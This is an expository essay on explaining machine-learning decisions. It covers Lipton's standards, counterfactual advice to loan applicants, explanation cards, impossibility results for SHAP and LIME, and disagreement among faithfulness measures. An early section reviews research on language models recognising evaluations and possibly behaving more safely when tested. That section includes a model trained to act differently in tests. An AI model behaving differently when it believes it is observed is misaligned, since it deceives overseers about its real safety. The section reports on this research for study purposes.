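Results from the second hospital would expose the problem without any explanation of the model, which is why Ghassemi and colleagues want validation on outside data. But such a test works only if the second hospital uses its machines differently, and testers who do not suspect the shortcut have no reason to look for such a hospital. A heat map that highlighted the word "portable" could give them a reason to look.

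### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model may respond differently if something in the prompt indicates a test. Drug trials have a similar problem, which they can reduce by keeping patients from knowing whether they received the drug.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. Its collection contained records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions. After each record, the researchers asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise from a genuine need, and scored the record by the share of answers that indicated a test. They calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real interaction, counting ties as half. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic,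 OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

These figures probably overstate how often models detect a test unprompted, since Li and colleagues asked them directly. Some of the ability may also depend on superficial clues such as the format of the prompts, which testers can change fairly easily. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best openly available model scored only 0.622 once the researchers controlled for format.

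It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and Li and colleagues did not test this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on behaviour when open reasoning models wrote that they were in a test. Aranguri and Bloom found that writing this made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety test. If a model refuses harmful requests more often in tests than in use, the tests make it seem safer than it is.

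The uncertainty already affects real assessments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions) because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. It also describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. In that case, a valid test required some knowledge of the model's internal workings.

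Another remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking the openings of past conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a new model write the next reply. Developers can use the replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with what happens after release. They don't have to imagine every kind of failure in advance, and everyone could see if the forecast was wrong. The method is hardest to apply to models that use tools, because testers may have to reconstruct files or websites that have since changed. Detecting very rare failures would also require a very large sample, since even 3,000 clean replies are compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand.

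### What a test can tell one person

Suppose a lender tests its model on 10,000 past applications and finds that 3% of its decisions were wrong, with the same error rate in every group. A regulator would have good evidence about the lender's decisions as a whole. An applicant the lender has just refused would know that such mistakes are uncommon, but not whether her refusal is one of them. The figure would not help her contest the decision or work out what to change before applying again.

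*The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* says that an explanation of a decision should identify the main factors, identify the decisive ones, or account for divergent results. An average error rate does none of these. Patients may need such reasons less than loan applicants do, because patients and their doctors usually both want the most accurate diagnosis, while an applicant may be in dispute with the lender. But a patient choosing between treatments may still want to know whether the model took account of something unusual about her.

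Besides test results and a description of the mechanism, people need to know how a system was developed. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* discusses a reading of European data protection law under which an explanation should help people judge whether a decision was reasonable. Such an explanation would cover how developers collected the data, which features they included or left out, and what effects they expected. A lender could provide all of this without knowing how its model combines the features.

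Testing can still address an individual case if the lender reruns the woman's application with one entry changed. This is a test because it needs only the model's outputs, but its result is also a counterfactual explanation.

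## What makes an explanation adequate

The four views disagree partly because their supporters want explanations for different purposes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the people who build a system with the people it makes decisions about. The builders ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, while the people affected ask whether it treats them fairly and what they could do differently next time. For example, rerunning a refused loan application with one entry changed can show the applicant how to get approved, but it reveals little about whether the lender's model treats other people fairly.

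In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described the same problem in research. Researchers called models interpretable without defining the word, and they wanted interpretability for reasons as different as building trust, discovering causes and checking fairness. He concluded that the word covers several ideas, so a claim that a model is interpretable means little without a definition. In each case, what engineers measure, usually accuracy on test records, differs from what people care about.

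### Predicting the output

The simplest standard is simulatability, a person's ability to predict a model's output from its explanation. In Lipton's strictest version, the person must be able to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No type of model automatically meets this standard, since a very deep decision tree could be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can contain up to 1,023 questions, but each applicant answers only ten. A clerk could work out one applicant's result in a minute without knowing how the tree treats most other applicants.

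A person can predict a model's outputs while being wrong about how it produces them. For example, someone who mistakenly believes that Claude adds numbers by carrying the 1 can still predict its sums.

### Knowing what would change

The philosopher James Woodward sets a more demanding standard, that an explanation should let people say what would have happened if something had been different. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but knows nothing else about it. He can name the cause, but he cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. The standard also rules out some explanations that predict well, such as the surrogate described earlier, which relied on income when the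 lender's model relied on postcode.

Methods such as LIME let people alter the inputs and watch the outputs. Páez does not count this as genuine counterfactual reasoning, which he thinks requires knowledge of how the model works. This requirement seems too strict for a question about a single change. If a lender reruns an application without a missed payment, the result shows exactly how the model's output changes, and the lender does not need to know how the model works. His objection is stronger for changes that nobody has tried. With 20 yes-or-no features, one applicant's file has 1,048,575 possible alternatives, and a few trials are a weak basis for generalising about the rest.

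### Finding errors

A list of reasons can expose a mistake in someone's file, and a readable model can expose a bad pattern such as the asthma rule. Neither helps much when the file is correct and the pattern is generally sound but the prediction is still wrong. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and 40 of them would repay a loan. A model that refuses all 100 is wrong about those 40, but the reasons listed for them are as accurate as those listed for the other 60.

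*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) argues that developers should also estimate and communicate how uncertain a prediction is. Loan applicants who learned that their estimated chance of repayment was 40% would have a better idea of how likely a mistake was than any list of reasons could give them.

Lipton adds that it matters where a model makes its mistakes. Letting the model decide does not reduce accuracy if it fails only on cases that people also get wrong, but human supervision may still be worthwhile if it fails on cases that people find easy.

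### Contesting or changing a decision

Lipton argues that to contest a decision, people need an explanation whose claims could be proved false, and a way to get the decision changed if they are. "Your income was below £45,000" meets the first condition because a payslip could disprove it. "Your profile resembles those of customers who defaulted" does not, because it gives the applicant nothing to check.

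An applicant who wants a different decision next time needs a target she can reach, whether or not the refusal was right. Providing one can conflict with the lender's interests. Lipton points out that people can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Someone who owes $2,000 on a $5,000 limit is using 40% of it. If the bank raises the limit to $8,000, she is using 25%, although she is no better able to repay. Advice like this helps applicants but can make the model less accurate.

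### Rules that are clear but make no sense

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who fills in the form entirely in capital letters, because past borrowers who did so defaulted more often. An applicant who knew this rule could predict the result, contest a refusal if she had used lower case, and avoid one next time. She would still not know whether writing in capitals was a good reason to refuse her a loan.

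In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems that critics of algorithms often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too complex to grasp even when people can inspect them. It is *nonintuitive* if people can understand the rules but cannot make sense of the statistical relationships behind them. An inscrutable model needs a clear description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one needs an explanation of why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas found that laws and technical methods dealt almost entirely with description.

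People easily miss this gap because they fill it with intuition. When a bank refuses someone for low income, most people supply the missing argument that poorer people find it harder to repay. Selbst and Barocas accept that intuition can identify obviously good and bad rules. But machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that nobody would have imagined, and intuition cannot judge those.

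Selbst and Barocas suggest examining how developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. The lender might have records showing that the capital-letters rule still worked for later customers, and that it had checked whether the rule mostly affected people whose first language uses a different alphabet. Such records can show that the lender was careful, but not whether it may refuse people for something with no apparent connection to repayment. Selbst and Barocas claim only that documentation can *sometimes* justify a model.

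### What each kind of list can do

| Standard | Lists that can meet it | Lists that usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Short rule lists and scorecards that are themselves the model; anchors, for the cases they cover | Feature attributions; a single counterfactual; written principles, unless the model follows them |
| Knowing what would change | Short rule lists and scorecards that are themselves the model; counterfactuals, for the change they describe | Feature attributions, if features interact |
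| Finding errors | Reason codes that name an entry in the file, for wrong data; readable models, for bad patterns | Any list, if the data and the pattern are sound but the prediction is wrong |
| Contesting or changing a decision | Accurate reasons that the applicant can check, for contesting it; counterfactuals, for changing it | Feature attributions, which give no target; surrogates that use different features from the model |
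| Judging whether it is justified | Short rules, with records of how and why developers chose them | Any list on its own, if the rule is nonintuitive |

Wachter and colleagues care most about contesting and changing decisions, and a counterfactual can be enough for that. Rudin also wants judges and doctors to see how a model treats every case, which a counterfactual cannot show. Researchers who trace mechanisms also ask what would happen if something were different, but they alter the network's internals as well as its inputs. Supporters of testing mainly want to know how often a system fails, which a list of reasons does not show.

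Wachter and Rudin could therefore both be right about the same counterfactual. Even if they agreed on a standard, they could still disagree about how often an accurate simple model exists and which standard a bank or court owes the people it judges.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Lipton notes that a model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its features include factors such as old age.

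Suppose a vaccine halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% for old people and from 4% to 2% for younger people. The two groups are the same size, but 80% of old people are vaccinated and only 20% of younger people are. Overall, 8.4% of vaccinated people get flu, compared with 7.2% of unvaccinated people. A model that doesn't use age would therefore treat vaccination as a sign of higher risk. Citing vaccination would accurately explain the model's prediction, but people would be wrong to avoid the vaccine because of it.

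In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks whether scientists can use an opaque model to understand the world. She argues that the main obstacle is usually *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject, rather than the model's opacity.

One of her examples, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, involves no machine learning. It represents a neighbourhood as a board with two types of coin. A coin moves to an empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are its own type. After enough moves, the coins form segregated clusters. The model shows that segregation *could* result from mild individual preferences, without institutional racism, but not that it did so in any real city. Evidence about why people actually move would help settle that question, but tracking every coin would not.

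Sullivan compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

A network called Deep Patient predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It was more accurate than its competitors but did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its designers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test does not distinguish people who develop it. Sullivan infers that the network relies partly on doctors' past decisions rather than on the causes of disease. Researchers can use the network to form hypotheses, but they would need further studies to confirm them.

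The last network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people had identified themselves as gay or straight. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which in 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women. Its designers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones, so its link to the theory is very weak, however accurate its guesses are.

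In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart (2022) reply to Sullivan that poor understanding of neural networks does limit what scientists can understand with them. They think Sullivan's claim fails if understanding something means being able to explain it.

Their reply is most convincing when a network discovers something new. If the melanoma network relied on a visual pattern that no dermatologist had described, doctors would have to identify the pattern before they could study it. Identifying it is difficult partly because, as *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* points out, such models do not explicitly represent physical quantities. Reducing link uncertainty can therefore require examining the model's internal workings.

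Sullivan accepts that people need a rough idea of what a network responds to, and she thinks heat maps can provide it. But heat maps have performed poorly on chest X-rays, so it is less certain that they can.

### Whether adequacy depends on the audience

Páez thinks researchers should aim for understanding of black boxes rather than explanations in the traditional philosophical sense, because those explanations have to be true and a simple account of a black box rarely is. He compares a good surrogate to an underground map, which distorts distances and tunnel positions to make the network easier to follow but must have the right lines, stations and interchanges.

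On his account, a surrogate is adequate depending on how well it fits the black box, how clearly its limits are stated, and whether its intended users can understand it. Users differ in background knowledge and available time. Doctors and parole officers who use a model are not expected to become computer scientists, so an explanation that is adequate for an engineer can be useless to them.

One objection is that an explanation would then be adequate whenever its audience liked it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) supports considering the audience but holds that the standard must remain "reasonably non-subjective". Lipton warns that developers who try to satisfy people's demands for explanation may, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible explanations". He compares this to university admissions, where officials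 have used virtues such as "leadership" to disguise racial discrimination.

Páez shares this concern. He warns that methods tailored to users' preferences tend to oversimplify, and two of his three conditions, fit and stated limits, do not depend on whether anyone is satisfied. The third, comprehensibility, can be tested by how well people use what they read, as well as by asking their opinion. In one study he cites, which asked only for opinions, 100 non-experts judged decision trees easier to understand than rule lists. In another, which tested use, 51 business students solved credit-scoring problems faster and more accurately with decision tables than with trees or rules.

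The questions an explanation has to answer and the time people have to read it can depend on the audience, but whether its answers are right does not.

### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should have to attach a card stating, in ordinary language, which conclusions people can and cannot draw from it.

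They imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000. She calculates that by raising her income to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a higher balance or income can't count against her, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that similar applicants would get the same advice. The bank's statement guarantees only that the model would approve someone with her present age and income and a balance of exactly $14,000.

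The card supplies the missing ranges. A counterfactual x′ is stable if there are limits *l* and *u* for each feature, one below and one above its value in x′, such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x between *l* and *u*

where f is the model's score and t is the threshold for approval. The card has to give the actual limits, because a counterfactual that is stable only within a few dollars would be little use to anyone. The researchers also prove that, without stability around either the counterfactual or the applicant's own case, a counterfactual is uninformative in a precise mathematical sense.

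One card is for a decision tree trained on German credit records. Its advice to the applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount will also work, as long as she does not open a current account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Applicants under 26.5 years old with no current account and savings below 100 Deutschmarks would get the same advice.

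The card is useful because few people would guess that opening a current account could stop them getting the loan. But it does not explain why opening an account should matter, so the applicant still cannot judge whether the rule is justified.

Cards for SHAP values are harder to write. A doctor might see that SHAP gives age a value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for patients of 53, and conclude that the model would predict a higher risk of heart disease if this patient were older. The opposite can be true. Suppose a model predicts the following risks, and the four kinds of patient are equally common:

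| | No chest pain | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10% | 60% |
| Older | 50% | 50% |

Among patients with chest pain, the SHAP value for age is −1.25 percentage points for younger patients and +1.25 for older ones. Yet the older patients have a lower predicted risk, 50% compared with 60%, because their SHAP value for chest pain is only 6.25 points, compared with 18.75 for the younger patients. A plot of the SHAP values for age would not show this difference in the values for chest pain.

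To catch this, Günther and colleagues plot the SHAP values for age of the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient. They then vary each patient's age in the model, keep everything else fixed, and add two lines showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the plot as roughly the effect of age on the model's prediction for similar patients only if the lines are close together. Even then, the plot describes only the model, not how ageing affects the heart.

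They also calculate how far interactions can spoil this reading. Let ε be the largest variance in any feature's SHAP values among similar patients with the same value of that feature. An additive model, like the readable one for pneumonia, can match the real model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the limit is 0.01, which allows a typical error of ten percentage points in a predicted risk. The actual error may be much smaller, but the guarantee weakens quickly as features are added.

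The cards rely on the provider to run these checks and report them honestly. Checking is much easier for a decision tree, whose limits can be read from its branches, than for a large neural network, where the provider might be able to test only a sample of the cases within a range. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether cards reduce misreadings to future studies. The loan card turns one sentence of advice into four short paragraphs, and an applicant in a hurry may read only the first.

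## How much of a complex model a short list captures

Suppose a model takes two independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and multiplies them. It outputs +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. The effect of changing one feature therefore depends on the value of the other, as with a hallway light that has a switch at each end.

On average, neither feature has any effect. Whether the first feature is 1 or −1, half the outputs are 1 and half are −1, so they average to 0. An additive summary, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, can therefore do no better than predict 0 every time. It explains none of the variance in the model's outputs.

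For this model, SHAP still gives each feature a value of 0.5 when both are 1, because whichever feature is added first leaves the expected output at 0, the second raises it to 1, and SHAP averages over both orders. The values add up to the output. But changing either feature lowers the output from 1 to −1, not by the 0.5 its SHAP value might suggest, and changing both leaves it at 1.

A model that averages the two features instead of multiplying them gets exactly the same SHAP values when both are 1, although it behaves very differently in the other cases:

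| First feature | Second feature | Output if the model multiplies | Output if the model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The SHAP values do narrow down the possible outputs. Someone who knows only the output in the top row has three left to find, and the SHAP values give two equations about them, which leaves one unknown.

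The problem here is that the list gives each feature a separate number, not that it is short. The sentence "The output is 1 if the features match and −1 if they differ" is just as short, and it describes the whole model.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, judge an explanation by the models it rules out. People usually know something about a model beforehand, for instance that it is a decision tree, and they know its output for the case in question. Many models fit those facts. An explanation rules out the ones that are incompatible with it, and it counts as informative if the models that remain form a less complex set:

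R(models that fit the output and the explanation) < R(models that fit the output)

R is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit noise. Each round of the calculation picks *n* cases at random, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the model in the set that best matches the labels. The score for the round is the average of each label multiplied by the model's output for that case, and R is the average score over many rounds. If outputs run from −1 to 1, R is 1 for a set flexible enough to match any labels and 0 for a set containing a single model. If the models that remain after an explanation fit noise as well as the set did before, the explanation doesn't help anyone predict how the model treats other people.

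An accurate explanation can still fail this test. "The model refused you because its output was a refusal" is true but rules out no models. An explanation that rules out only a few models also fails. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its slope is zero at almost every point. Learning that the slope is zero for one applicant rules out only the trees that jump exactly at that point, and the remaining trees can fit noise as well as the full set could.

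Günther and colleagues prove that four common kinds of explanation fail, for much the same reason, when the model could be arbitrarily complex. A flexible enough model can match the explanation and still do anything in other cases.

LIME's numbers approximate the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output at the applicant's own case. If a model's output follows an almost straight line overall but has tiny, steep ripples, the slope at one point depends on the ripple there and gives no information about the line.

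SHAP draws on a wider range of cases, but its values for an applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with hers. If the lender records features such as income very finely, hardly anyone else will share a value with her. A deep enough tree could then treat everyone else in any way and still give her the same SHAP values. The proof also covers additive models built from such trees, which is surprising because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to an additive model exactly.

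An anchor rule that holds in 95% of the cases it covers does not show which cases are the exceptions, so a deep decision tree could treat any thousand of the people the rule covers as exceptions without changing that figure. An ordinary counterfactual gives the model's decision for one other case, and the model could decide differently for a case nearly identical to that one.

The explanations become informative if people know that the model is simple enough, or if the explanation comes with a guarantee:

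| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable models | The model's slopes are limited in size and cannot change too fast; or they are limited in size and the provider guarantees that the explanation is stable around the case |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree has a known maximum depth; or the rule has no exceptions |
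| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous models | The tree has a known maximum depth; or slopes are limited and the provider also gives the score; or no closer case would change the decision |

Shallow trees help because they have few leaves. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight. The applicant's own output uses one and a counterfactual uses another, which leaves at most six to fit noise with instead of seven. A rule without exceptions helps because it settles the decision for a whole region of cases at once. A counterfactual known to be the nearest does the same, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision she did, but practical search methods do not guarantee that they have found the nearest one.

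The test is pass or fail, so an explanation can pass while giving very little information about the model. A gradient passes for a straight-line model, which it describes completely, but it also passes for a model whose slope can change a thousand times faster than anyone would expect, as long as that rate has some limit. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

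Failing the test can also mean less than it seems. The proofs assume that features vary continuously, so an exact combination of values almost never recurs. Combinations do recur in the earlier example of a lender with four equally common kinds of applicant, where a counterfactual about the missed payment shows the lender's decision for a quarter of all applicants. Even where features are continuous, a refused applicant may care about only one alternative. The theorem is a reason not to generalise from an explanation to other applicants, or to the same applicant with a different income next year.

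### Opposite models with the same list

A related result concerns advice about what to change. Suppose two lenders approve anyone who scores at least 55, and both give an applicant 50. Each scores applicants on two yes-or-no features, and the four possible combinations are equally common.

| Change to the application | Score from lender A | Score from lender B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Either feature alone | 60 | 40 |
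| Both features | 30 | 70 |

At both lenders, the average score is 50 and each feature has a SHAP value of zero. Lender A would approve the applicant if she changed either feature but not if she changed both. Lender B would approve her only if she changed both. Her SHAP list is the same at each lender, so she cannot tell from it which one she is dealing with.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that any complete and linear attribution method can give a feature the same attribution whether the output rises or falls with that feature near the applicant's case. If the range of possible models is rich enough, someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess which is true. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if the attributions for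 the sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. SHAP has both properties.

Such pairs of models exist, but the theorem does not show that banks commonly use them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions with one number per feature fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. In the hallway example, one number for the pair would be enough, but someone has to find the right groups first.

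### Rebuilding models from their explanations

These proofs show what could go wrong but not how often it does, which Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. Their idea was that anyone with an accurate account of what each feature does in a model should be able to reconstruct the model's outputs from that account alone.

They compared LIME and SHAP with two methods that draw a curve for each feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets the feature to one value in every record, keeps the other features unchanged, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Like SHAP, this can create impossible records when features are correlated. Accumulated local effects (ALE) reduces the problem by dividing the feature's range into narrow intervals. It measures how much the output changes across each interval, using only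 the records already in it, and adds up the changes from one interval to the next.

LIME and SHAP give each feature an attribution for a single record, so Selbæk and Hammer had to convert these attributions into curves. For each feature, they sorted the records into 20 groups by the feature's value, averaged its attributions in each group, and joined the averages. To predict the model's output for a new record, they read each feature's effect off its curve and added up the effects and one constant. They fitted nothing else, so a good score had to come from the explanation.

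The score was R², calculated on records they had held back:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the model's outputs and their average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The study used 13 data sets and four types of model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. As a check, the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, which preserves the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values.

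| Method | R² with the real curves | R² with shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

The shuffled curves did worse than no explanation at all, so the real ones contained information about the models. LIME scored low partly because its usual settings shrink its numbers towards zero. When the researchers allowed each curve to be stretched or compressed to fit, LIME's score rose to 0.762, and SHAP's rose less, to 0.823.

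SHAP's lead depends on correlated features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model. Accordingly, SHAP scored 0.005 below PDP on artificial data with independent features, whereas it led by 0.096 on the real data. However, no additive method can capture the interactions, so a model like the hallway light would score zero with all of them.

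The averages warrant some caution. They exclude one data set because PDP failed so badly on one of its models that this failure dominated the results. The paper, which grew out of a bachelor's thesis, also doesn't test how the scores depend on the number of groups.

The study also bears on Rudin's case for readable models. On the data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, the black boxes ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time. The figure was 89.5% for predictors rebuilt from SHAP and 90.0% for an additive model trained directly on the outcomes. Selbæk and Hammer think this favours black boxes with explanations, because users keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown them. Rudin could reply that the additive model is within two points of the black boxes and needs no separate explanation.

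### How both results can be true

Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP can reveal nothing useful about a model, yet Selbæk and Hammer recovered about 80% of the variance in models' outputs from SHAP explanations. One difference is that the proof concerns a single explanation, while the experiment combined many. This cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because Günther and colleagues point out that if each explanation is uninformative, combining them doesn't help.

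The more important difference is in the models. Hourly temperature readings help us estimate the temperature at half past only because temperature changes gradually. Günther and colleagues' negative results allow for models whose outputs jump between similar inputs. Selbæk and Hammer's models were trained in the ordinary way on small tables, with 5 to 57 features, and tuned to predict new records well, which probably makes erratic behaviour less likely.

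Selbæk and Hammer learned that these models were so well behaved by running them on the held-back records, which the explanations alone could not have shown. A lender could run the same test and publish the score with its explanations, but an applicant who receives only a list cannot check whether the model is well behaved.

### From full curves to three reasons

The 0.798 comes from much more than a short list. It uses a curve for every feature, with up to 20 points on each. For the spam data set, which has 57 features, that makes up to 1,140 numbers. Selbæk and Hammer did not test what remains if people see only three or four reasons.

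The share of a model's behavior that a short list captures could vary widely, even between models of the same simple form. In a weighted sum of 20 independent yes-or-no features, each true half the time, the top three features account for 15% of the variance in the output if all the weights are equal, and about 98% if each weight is half the one before. A list of three reasons would therefore omit most of the first model but be nearly complete for the second.

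Interactions can also put the wrong reasons at the top of the list. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give refused applicants. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors, then names those with the largest shares.

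In their example, late payments add 3 points to an applicant's risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. The procedure splits those 4 points evenly, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the bank's figure for the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

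Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would raise the score would solve this problem but create another. Suppose the applicant loses the 4 points if either factor is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one would not change the score, so this ranking would give both factors zero, although together they lower the score by 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that works in both situations. A notice could describe the two factors as a pair, but the sentence would be more complicated.

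The choice of reference applicant also matters. The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a reference who was better than most applicants on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead for someone close to the approval threshold, because a refused applicant needs to know where she fell short of that threshold.

### Methods that disagree

People who build models often encounter these differences. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

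Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers, because different methods measure different things. They considered two explanations to disagree if the top features differed, appeared in a different order, or pushed in opposite directions. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also appear in the same position. For example, the ranked lists "debt, missed payments, income" and "missed payments, debt, age" have a feature agreement of two-thirds and a rank agreement of zero.

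The researchers then compared six methods on several models. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, which had seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, partly because it was measured on the top five features, and any two lists of five out of seven share at least three. The methods disagreed more on German credit records, which had 20 features. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, with words as features, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1.

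Disagreement also tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler models, so it was often worst where people most needed an explanation. In one exception, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when they explained photographs by dividing them into patches.

Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, but readers have to know what a given list measures. Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

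### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

There are many ways to measure how faithful a list is to the model, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Measuring faithfulness therefore may not settle which list to use.

*Infidelity* checks whether the numbers on a list correctly predict what happens when features change. *Sufficiency* keeps only the listed features, replaces the others with neutral values, and checks whether the model's score stays high. *Comprehensiveness* removes the listed features and checks whether the score falls. In their example, a model with four features gives a case a score of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one it is. Three explanations each pick out two features:

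| Features listed | Average squared error in predicting single changes (lower is better) | Score with only these features (higher is better) | Score without these features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The one that lists features 1 and 2 predicts every single change perfectly, but those two features alone support a score of only 1 out of 20.

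Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling a list "faithful" does not make clear what it means. "Debt and missed payments" could mean that the decision depended on these two features, or that they were enough to produce it whatever else was in the file. An auditor has to decide which meaning matters before choosing a measure. The first is usually more useful to a refused applicant, because she wants to know what to correct.

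Other measures can fail to track accuracy. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six measures rated the originals higher. Their own R² did so 96.7% of the time, and the best established measure 98.0%. Infidelity worked well when the damage was heavy random noise, but it rated shuffled curves above the real ones in about two-thirds of comparisons.

The damaged version of an explanation scored higher than the original about 65% of the time on sparseness, which rewards explanations that concentrate on a few features. Random noise tends to exaggerate some features at the expense of others, so a damaged explanation can look more focused. Selecting explanations because they are short and clear is therefore risky, since an explanation can gain those qualities by becoming less accurate.

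### The right outputs from the wrong feature

Even a list that reproduces a model's outputs almost perfectly may name the wrong features. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that uses race to imitate a model that doesn't. Suppose a model flags every defendant with more than three earlier arrests and has no access to race. In a city with a history of unequal policing, 90% of black defendants and 10% of white defendants have such a record. A surrogate that flags all black defendants and no white ones would have high fidelity, matching the model for 90% of defendants, but it would wrongly suggest that the model uses race.

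The reverse mistake is at least as serious. If the model itself used race, a surrogate based on earlier arrests would also agree with it 90% of the time, so the discriminatory model would appear to rely on criminal records.

Neither fidelity scores nor Selbæk and Hammer's R² can distinguish these possibilities if calculated only on ordinary records, in which race and arrests usually go together. An auditor could tell the two cases apart by rerunning the model with only a defendant's race changed.

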